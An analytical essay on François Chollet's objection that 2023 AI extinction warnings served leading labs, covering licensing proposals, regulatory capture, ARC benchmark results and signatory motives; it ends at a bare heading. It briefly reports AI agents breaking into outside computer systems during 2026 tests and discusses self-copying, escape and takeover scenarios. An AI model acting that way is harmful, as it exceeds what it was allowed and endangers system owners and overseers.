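# François Chollet's regulatory-capture objection to the 2023 warnings of AI extinction risk

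## The 2023 statements, the licensing proposals and the meaning of regulatory capture

In spring 2023, two public statements brought the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into mainstream politics. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. Between the two statements, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to consider licensing the most capable AI models.

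François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library and then an engineer at Google, reportedly replied on X that the extinction warnings were unfounded and served the leading AI companies. His objection combines three claims: people warn of extinction because they gain from it (the motive claim), the warnings are unfounded (the truth claim), and rules justified by the warnings would favour the companies already in the lead (the effect claim). Each could be true without the others. The effect claim depends most on the details of the proposals, which differed a good deal.

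### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable by outsiders. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

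The signatories also wanted measures that would outlast the six-month pause: new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for licences or mention open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, although they did want tools to "track model leaks". A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would also have applied to developers of open models.

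Within days, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market, and that it addressed "a very small pool of actors". The institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable proxy for how powerful a system is.

It is hard to say whom such a pause would have helped. It would have stopped only the incumbent labs (the companies leading in 2023, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) and any close rivals. However, OpenAI was already selling GPT-4, which competitors could have matched but not passed during the six months. The institute expected six months to be too short for others to catch up, and believed that the labs would welcome a pause if they were not under pressure from competition.

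The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is far shorter. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's stated purpose was to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. The statement doesn't propose a pause, a regulator, a licence, a threshold or any other policy, so someone could sign it and oppose every AI bill then under discussion. Many academics signed it, as did the heads of the three incumbent labs. If it helped those labs, it did so by strengthening the case for proposals made elsewhere, including OpenAI's own, published in the preceding two weeks.

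### What OpenAI asked for in May 2023

In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before they train or release a model above some threshold. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, given to a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee on 16 May, Altman (2023) recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted testing before release and safety standards that a broad group of experts would keep up to date.

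Altman was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing for Tech Policy Press. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would set tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results.

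Senator Jon Ossoff then pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman answered that a threshold of computing power would be easiest to set, though regulators would have to raise or lower it as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities because he thought it more accurate, and his examples were the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source models and independent researchers would fall under a lighter framework. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, rather than for what models could do at the time.

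The other two witnesses disagreed about a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, favoured an agency. But when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with it, Marcus named regulatory capture, by which he meant rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman, whom critics would later accuse of seeking capture, had just made much the same point. He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden a company like his could handle might be too much for a smaller one.

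Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a longer-range plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), using "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even AGI. They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. They did not want development to stop. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

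Under the heading "What's not in scope", they exempted companies and open-source projects from licences and audits for models "below a significant capability threshold". They judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and warned against applying the same standards to technology far below the threshold.

The exemption counts against the crudest version of the capture charge. A company that wanted to bury its small competitors in paperwork would hardly propose to leave them out. But OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, and a firm below it is, almost by definition, not yet a rival at the frontier. The firm would need a licence at about the point where it became one. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman expected a relatively small number of companies to build the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit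 in that, since regulators would have fewer developers to watch. (By May 2025 his testimony to Congress was, in the words of Fortune (2025), "worlds away" from all this.)

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it exists to restrain, often by keeping competitors out. The idea is older than its best-known source, the 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

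Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. An industry may want cash subsidies or help in fixing prices, among other things, but he thought that control over the entry of new rivals was often worth more than cash. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He argued that the oil industry sought a quota rather than a subsidy because existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. The voters who pay for such arrangements rarely resist, because each loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile.

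Stigler gave examples of regulation limiting entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously. He also gave a section of the paper to occupational licences, which he called an effective barrier to entry because working without a licence is a crime.

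A rule can also favour large firms without any lobbying, because some costs are the same for small firms as for large ones. If a new safety rule cost every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and reporting, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on compliance. A company with revenue of $10 million would spend 50%, and would probably close or sell itself to a larger one. If the rule instead cost every firm 0.5% of its revenue, the large company would still pay $5 million, the small one would pay $50,000, and neither would gain an advantage. The fixed cost does the same damage to competition whatever the motives of the people who wrote the rule.

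Some rules with respectable aims have burdened small companies more than large ones. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman cites the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. He also cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer but whose administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

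Stigler's thesis is too broad to apply to AI without qualification. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, a later assessment, the regulation scholars Carrigan and Coglianese note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper and that "as a rule" is an overstatement. Industries often fight regulation and lose. Within a decade of the paper, the US government had begun to deregulate airlines and trucking, which a theory of regulation as an entry barrier did not predict. Carrigan and Coglianese also fault Stigler for assuming that a regulation that helps an industry must hurt the public, when it may do both some good. Evidence that OpenAI would have profited from licensing would therefore not show that licensing was a bad idea.

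Stigler acknowledged that politics sometimes favours small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. OpenAI's exemption for models below a threshold would similarly have favoured small firms, and would have spared the $10 million company in the example altogether. If the threshold was high, the fixed cost would also have been less of a burden for firms above it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated that GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train, and a $5 million compliance bill is 5% of that. For firms able to train at that scale, the bigger obstacle would be Stigler's original one, the need for permission.

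### Why licensing bears hardest on open models

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) directed his criticism at requiring permission to build advanced AI models. He published the essay in July 2023 as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Under licensing, a newcomer would have to apply before building a model as good as the best existing ones. An unelected board would decide who could build what might be the most powerful technology in the world, and Howard thought such a board would be an obvious target for regulatory capture.

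Open models face a further difficulty because of how developers distribute them. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models on its own servers and those of its partner Microsoft, and customers send their requests to those servers. Altman told the Senate that this arrangement lets the company watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI could also switch a model off if a regulator ordered it off the market. A developer that publishes weights can do neither, because the file sits on other people's computers, where the developer can't see how they use it, and deleting the original download leaves every copy in place. At the Senate hearing Marcus had asked for an agency with authority to "call things back", but nobody could carry out such an order for published weights. A legal duty to monitor a model's use, or to recall it, would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

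Howard reached the same conclusion by considering safety guarantees. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can ensure that its users will never do harm with it. A company can offer assurances only about a restricted service built on top of the model, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests. An open developer with an identical model cannot offer the same assurances, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them (train them further on new data for a new purpose). Howard concluded that such guarantees are "incompatible with open source frontier models". He favored regulating risky applications instead, and requiring disclosure from anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure.

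His argument is about the effects of licensing and does not depend on the extinction warnings being false. If AI turns out to be merely useful, he wrote, licensing might bring some capture of a valuable market, and "we can live with it". He worried about the case in which AI becomes enormously powerful. Then the employees of a few companies would have the full model, everyone else would have a narrow, supervised service, and the gap between them could itself become dangerous.

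Howard also argued in the essay that controls on models would fail, because thieves can copy weights and volunteers can pool their home computers to train new ones. But if evasion were that easy, licensing could hardly lock in the incumbent labs for long. He would reply that the law-abiding public would lose access while criminals and governments kept it. That is plausible, but it describes a less complete monopoly than the one he warned of elsewhere.

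How much this mattered in 2023 depended on the threshold at which licensing began. By Howard's account, the best open models that July were level with the cheaper commercial ones and behind GPT-4, so a rule that began above GPT-4 would have covered none of them. But they were improving quickly and would eventually have crossed a fixed threshold. The white paper gave a safety reason for withholding the weights of potentially dangerous models until someone could show that release was safe, because a developer who finds a dangerous capability after publication cannot take the model back. This gives regulators a reason to want a recall duty, but it also means that developers of open models could not comply with one.

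## Chollet's argument and its grounds

Chollet plainly dismissed the idea of an AI takeover in his published posts, going further than Howard, who could oppose licensing without calling the extinction warnings false. Others say Chollet also accused the people giving the warnings of serving the leading AI companies, but no dated post in which he does so has been found.

### What Chollet wrote

Chollet was complaining about AI hype before the pause letter appeared. In January 2023 he posted a Twitter thread comparing the mood in AI to the excitement in 2021 over web3, a wave of blockchain-based internet ventures. Futurism's *Money Trouble* quoted his objection to "narratives based on zero data". He was writing about enthusiasm for generative AI, not yet about fear of extinction. Venture capitalists had put an estimated $1.37 billion into generative AI the year before.

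He addressed that fear directly in posts from his time at Google, reported in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He called "AI doomers" an eschatological cult, one organised around the end of the world. He said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance by then, and he called these "singularitarians" a cult too. He thought a takeover by something like Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was not worth worrying about because AI still lacked intelligence and generality.

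In the same article, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described the doomsayers as a small number of radicals with rich, frightened donors and great influence over regulators. Readers could easily credit this political accusation to Chollet. His complaint in the article was about the harm to believers, and he directed it at the optimists as well.

In a 2023 post that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Chollet accepted that some things in AI "may need regulation". He could still object to particular rules, such as licences for training large models, but this position is far from a charge of regulatory capture.

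Many other people made that charge. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundups of AI news, quoted several people who responded to the CAIS statement by accusing its signatories of wanting market dominance or free publicity. Chollet was not among them. Mowshowitz's earlier survey of responses to the pause letter, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, doesn't mention him either. Neither roundup supports the attribution to Chollet, but his absence is only weak evidence against it because both were incomplete.

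### Why the three claims are independent

An executive could sign the CAIS statement purely to slow down competitors and still be right that AI might kill everyone, and a professor with nothing to gain could sign it in good faith and be mistaken. A licensing rule could favour OpenAI even if its supporters were sincere and the danger was real. Someone could also lobby cynically for a rule and end up worse off under it.

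Critics in 2023 disagreed about the hidden motive behind the warnings. In Mowshowitz's roundup, someone posting under the name Beff Jezos wrote that lab leaders owned large stakes in the incumbent companies and would gain from "pulling up the ladder behind them". Mowshowitz called this "blatantly untrue". Ryan Calo, a law professor, thought a far-fetched danger suited the companies because guarding against it would require little change to their business, whereas dealing with AI's effects on jobs, privacy and the environment would be expensive. Talk of extinction also made their products sound very powerful.

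These two accounts lead to different predictions. A company trying to capture its regulator wants strict rules that it can afford and its rivals can't, while one trying to distract the public wants no expensive rules at all. Critics often made both accusations at once, which means that nothing the companies do can count against the claim about their motives. Support for regulation looks like capture, and opposition looks like proof that the warnings were never serious. Calo himself conceded that many signatories believed what they had signed.

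Chollet's documented posts support the truth claim but fit poorly with the motive claim. People who stop saving for retirement because they expect to be dead by then have nothing to gain from the belief, and calling a movement a cult implies that most of its members are sincere. Its leaders could still be exploiting them, but Chollet would have had to argue that separately. His posts are compatible with the effect claim but do not establish it.

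Chollet's conclusion also depends most on his claim that the extinction warnings are unfounded. If he is right, a licensing scheme based on them has drawbacks and no corresponding benefit, and even a small advantage to incumbent labs is reason enough to reject it. If the danger is real, that advantage must be weighed against the protection that licensing might provide. His reasons for thinking the warnings unfounded therefore matter a good deal to his objection.

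### Intelligence as the ability to learn

One of his reasons goes back to his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve the design again, and soon becomes far more intelligent than people. Many arguments for extinction risk have relied on a similar process.

Chollet argued that extra intelligence eventually stops increasing a person's impact. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quoted, he wrote that a person with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact in their field than one with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, scored 124. Chollet estimated that about 50,000 living people had an IQ of 170 or more, and asked how many of them would ever solve a problem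 a tenth as important as Watson's. He expected civilisation and AI to keep raising human intelligence, but at a linear pace.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because two famous scientists' test scores are a small sample and all the people in the comparison have brains of similar size and speed. An AI system could differ from them in ways that IQ tests don't measure. For example, its owners could run thousands of copies of it, or run it much faster than a human brain works.

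Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* made a more careful case. He argued there that AI researchers had confused intelligence with skill. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else, because its developers can obtain almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The core of his formula, much simplified, is a ratio:

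intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. The full definition averages over many tasks and gives more weight to valuable ones. Suppose two systems begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred practice rounds and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a skill test, but the first would rate as far more intelligent on Chollet's measure.

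By this standard, he had a low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In a February 2024 post, which Willison also reproduced, he called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that worked through memorisation and interpolation (producing answers that lie between examples in the training data). He thought this could be extremely useful for automating known tasks but would fail whenever a system had to adapt to something new.

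This matters for extinction risk because a system trying to take over the world would face a long series of situations that nobody had faced before, including people working hard to stop it. If it could only recombine what was in its training data, it would soon fail. And if making LLMs larger would never give them the ability to adapt, then the rapid progress from one GPT model to the next was the wrong trend to extrapolate when warning of extinction.

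But this shows at most that 2023-style LLMs, even larger ones, could not cause extinction by taking over. The CAIS statement concerned AI in general, and Altman wanted licences for systems approaching AGI. Chollet has never held that AGI is impossible. A profile reposted on supernova.place describes him as sharing Altman's dream of building it, although he called the idea that OpenAI had practically done so "absolutely clown shoes". He therefore disagreed with those who warned of extinction partly about how soon such systems would arrive and how they would be built. Someone who accepted everything in the 2019 paper could still sign the CAIS statement because they were worried about whatever comes after LLMs.

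### From o3 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test based on his theory, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid in each pair into the other, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering old answers should help little.

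For years the results supported Chollet's view. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, solved about 5% of the ARC puzzles, which most people find easy. That summer Chollet told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted larger LLMs would solve ARC. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* praised their conversation as a rare good-faith exchange between people who disagreed about scaling. In a later talk, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet attributed some of the models' apparent progress to human annotators patching one weakness at a time. The summary adds that most AI experts seemed to share his view of scaling.

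In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet announced the result himself for ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. He called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, but said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning before it answered, which ordinary LLMs did not do.

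That guess supports part of his earlier position, that making LLMs larger would not be enough, because o3 was more than a larger LLM. But o3 was still built on an LLM, and it arrived within months of his prediction. The distinction would have mattered little to a policymaker who had heard in 2024 that such systems could not handle novelty.

Later versions of the benchmark were harder. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on the second version. The third replaced the static puzzles with interactive environments that a player has to explore. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%.

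By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published the same month. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that people still contribute something when they arrange the test to suit the model, though even the lower score is far above 1%.

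Models took about five years to come close to human performance on the original ARC. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to nearly 96% in eighteen months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to their November 2026 level in about eight months. When Chollet announced the o3 result, he proposed that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. People can still devise such tasks, but each new set has lasted less time than the one before. His description of language models as memorisers and interpolators, whether or not it was fair in 2023, does not fit the systems of late 2026.

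### What ARC scores imply about danger

A high ARC score means that a system can infer unfamiliar rules from little evidence in a small, closed world. This removes Chollet's main reason for thinking that AI could not cope with novelty. But a model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still be safe, because the score does not measure what the model will try to do when acting alone, whether it would resist correction, or whether it could carry out a plan for months against determined opponents.

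Low scores were never good evidence of safety either. If skill and intelligence are different things, as Chollet argues, a system can have a great deal of dangerous skill and hardly any intelligence. A model that had only memorised and recombined the literature on pathogens might still help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers Altman named to the Senate. ARC measures something an AI would need to outmanoeuvre humanity by itself, but it is little help in judging the risk of people misusing AI or of AI causing damage through recklessness. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic (September 2026) examined some of these break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. They show that models can do harm nobody asked for, though harm on that scale is nowhere near extinction.

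The ARC results therefore weaken Chollet's argument that the warnings are false, but they don't prove the warnings right. Anyone who wants to dismiss extinction risk now needs a different reason, such as that developers will be able to control highly capable systems or that society will have time to respond to early failures.

### Applying the motive test to Chollet

If financial interest is a reason to discount the people who warned of extinction, it should also count against those who dismissed the warnings. Chollet worked for Google in 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division, Google DeepMind, signed the CAIS statement, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

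Chollet's employment at Google is not evidence about what he believed, because the facts fit opposite readings. He was contradicting some of the most senior people at his own company, which could suggest that he was disinterested. But Google stood to lose from strict limits on AI, so reassuring the public could equally be seen as helping the company.

His interests changed when he left Google after nine years and, in 2025, co-founded an AI lab called Ndea. The lab is seeking a route to AGI that does not rely only on making LLMs larger, so its founders benefit if investors believe that larger LLMs will not reach AGI. A licensing rule would also hurt a new lab if it took effect just as the lab became a serious competitor. A hostile critic could question his motives on these grounds as easily as critics questioned Altman's.

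Dismissing Chollet's view as promotion for his lab would be a poor argument, because he published his theory of intelligence in 2019, years before he had a lab to promote. He has since given o3 credit for a result that damaged his own forecast, which also suggests sincerity. The same kind of evidence should count against the charge of self-interest for anyone who warned of extinction before having an AI company to protect, or who has lost something by giving the warning.

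In February 2026 Chollet reportedly praised Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and another signatory of the CAIS statement. This praise makes it harder to cite Chollet for the view that the heads of the leading labs talk about extinction only for gain, though it doesn't mean he accepts Amodei's forecasts.

### The versions of LeCun, Ng and Mitchell

LeCun made the accusation that people often associate with Chollet. In a post of 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" through massive corporate lobbying. The academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, shared the executives' fears, but he accused them only of "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open research.

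LeCun asserted the other two claims as well. He called the doomsday scenarios "preposterous", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, and predicted that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control of AI, with grave results for democracy and cultural diversity. Like Howard, he was willing to accept regulation of products. His employer, Meta, had a stake because it was giving away its Llama models and might profit if other developers adopted them as a standard. The Decoder still thought he was probably speaking for himself, because a researcher of his standing could have worked anywhere.

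Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, was milder about motives. In *Existential Risk?*, written a week after the CAIS statement, he said that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He then asked people who were worried how it might happen. Some described a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon. Others described an AI inadvertently wiping out humanity, much as people have wiped out other species. Ng wrote in *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* that he found these arguments vague and that they amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove.

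Chollet's complaint concerned the burden of proof. It is reasonable against a confident prediction of doom, but weaker against the CAIS statement, which called only for the risk to be a priority and gave no probability. Ng also made the effect claim, more openly than Chollet. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) he urged governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development, and DailyAI reported his concern that large technology companies were steering the debate to gain market dominance. But by Mowshowitz's account, Ng had responded to the pause letter by calling for regulation on transparency and auditing while opposing a government moratorium.

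Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, came closest to Chollet in her reasoning. She too studies abstraction, and has built her own set of ARC-style puzzles to test which concepts AI systems grasp. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Without relying on a claim of regulatory capture, she maintained that the scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as spreading bias and misinformation.

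## The replies from Yudkowsky and from the list of signatories

The charge that extinction warnings serve the incumbent labs is hard to apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted those labs to stop training large models altogether, or to most signatories of the CAIS statement, who were university professors. Both cases mainly weaken the claim about the warners' motives, and critics had reasonable answers to each.

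### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet and his article in TIME

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and by 2023 he had been warning about the danger for about twenty years. No exchange between him and Chollet about regulatory capture has been found. They had argued earlier about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, answered Chollet's essay on the subject.

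Part of that dispute concerned the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet took it to mean that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. Yudkowsky thought this misread the theorem, because most of the possible problems it covers have no order in them, whereas the real world is full of regularities that a good learner can exploit in unfamiliar situations. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who later signed the CAIS statement, also rejected Chollet's use of the theorem and thought his certainty unwarranted.

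This reply addresses the truth claim directly, but it only rebuts one argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible. It gives no reason to expect one, and Yudkowsky is far more confident of disaster than it justifies.

Yudkowsky explained in TIME on 29 March 2023 why he had not signed the pause letter. He respected the people who had, and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. If anyone built an AI much smarter than people under conditions like those of 2023, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that developers did not know how to make such a system care about human beings, and that a system that did not care would use the planet's resources for something else. People would lose any contest with it. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he thought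 people would not get a second attempt with superhuman AI. He thought making it safe could easily take thirty years.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a note added two days later, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he did not expect any of this to happen.

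In 2023 the incumbent labs were the most likely to qualify for any licence, but under Yudkowsky's plan nobody would qualify. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, but it could not have built GPT-5, and much of its value to investors depended on future models. Yudkowsky also criticised the labs by name. He said OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to control AI, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

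Yudkowsky had interests of his own, since MIRI depends on donors who share his fears and his reputation rests on those fears, but these interests gave him no reason to help OpenAI. His example therefore refutes the motive claim if the claim is about everyone who warns of extinction, but not if it is only about the heads of the labs.

He did suggest how those heads and their staff could be sincere. He wrote that many researchers at the labs thought they were heading for catastrophe but kept working because they expected others to carry on if they resigned. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone might prefer that all of them stop but nobody gains by stopping alone. If he was right, a company's decision to keep building is weak evidence that its leaders do not believe their own warnings.

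### Who signed the CAIS statement

The statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, counted more than 250 university professors among them, or roughly seven in ten. Critics said that the signatories wanted to advertise AI products or distract the public from the companies' business models. Belfield replied that professors had no such products or business models to protect.

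His count leaves about 100 names for company staff, politicians, philanthropists, campaigners and everybody else. There seems to be no separate figure for company staff on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave no totals, but it said the center had confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, emphasized the variety of the signatories more than their number. The release described a coalition of AI experts with philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Hendrycks compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. In a tweet that KION reported, he credited the idea for the statement to David Krueger, a Cambridge AI professor, which would mean that it did not originate with the labs.

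Someone who only glanced at the list could easily have missed the professors. The release put Altman, Hassabis and Amodei first among its notable signatories, and the New York Times headline attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders". Company people also cluster near the top of the center's own page. Of the first 50 names in a copy from October 2024, 21 belonged to people who worked for technology companies, including 12 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. (This counts David Silver, who was at both Google DeepMind and University College London, as company staff.)

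Other signatories besides Silver also had two employers. The Center for AI Safety lists Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto as also working for Anthropic, and Elad Hazan of Princeton as also working for Google DeepMind. Counting them only as professors overstates the independence of the list. The error is probably small, since even if one professor in ten had a company post, about 225 would not.

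Several signatories had clearer reasons to stay silent than to sign. The environmentalist Bill McKibben risked drawing attention away from climate change, the cause of his career. He told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Geoffrey Hinton had given up his job at Google to speak about the danger. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who help run the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also signed.

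### What a signature proves

Belfield's argument is about probability. A signature is good evidence of belief only if people who don't believe the warning would rarely sign it.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that before seeing any signatures, you think 20 out of 100 heads of AI labs believe the warning and 80 do not. The believers sign 60% of the time. The others sign 40% of the time, because a signature brings publicity and might help bring about rules that suit their companies. That produces 12 sincere signatures and 32 insincere ones, so the chance that a given signer believes the warning is 12 out of 44, or 27%, which is only slightly higher than your original estimate of 20%.

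Now imagine 100 professors, again with 20 believers. Half the believers sign, but only 5% of the others do, because they have little to gain. This time there are 10 sincere signatures and 4 insincere ones, and the chance that a signer believes the warning is 10 out of 14, or 71%. In general:

odds of belief after signing = odds before × (rate at which believers sign ÷ rate at which non-believers sign)

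The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by the ratio of signing rates, which is 1.5 for the lab heads and 10 for the professors, gives odds of 0.375 and 2.5. Someone who suspects that professors also have much to gain from signing should use a lower ratio for them. With a ratio of 3, the figure for professors falls from 71% to 43%.

All of this is evidence about sincerity, not about whether AI could cause extinction. The professors' agreement is some evidence on that question, because many of them know the technology well, but the list isn't a survey and doesn't show how many people declined to sign or never heard of the statement. According to The Decoder, LeCun maintained that most academics supported open AI research and that Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were notable exceptions. The list can't settle whether he was right, because it includes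 only people who agreed with a sentence about extinction.

Not everyone who signed sincerely, rather than as marketing, believed the statement's claim about extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed it and then wrote, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that deserve serious effort but not panic, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

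No one can say how many others read the sentence as he did. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could also sign it as comfortably as Yudkowsky could. The signatures are therefore better evidence that these people took AI risk seriously than that they expected a catastrophe.

### Why most Big Tech chiefs dismissed the risk

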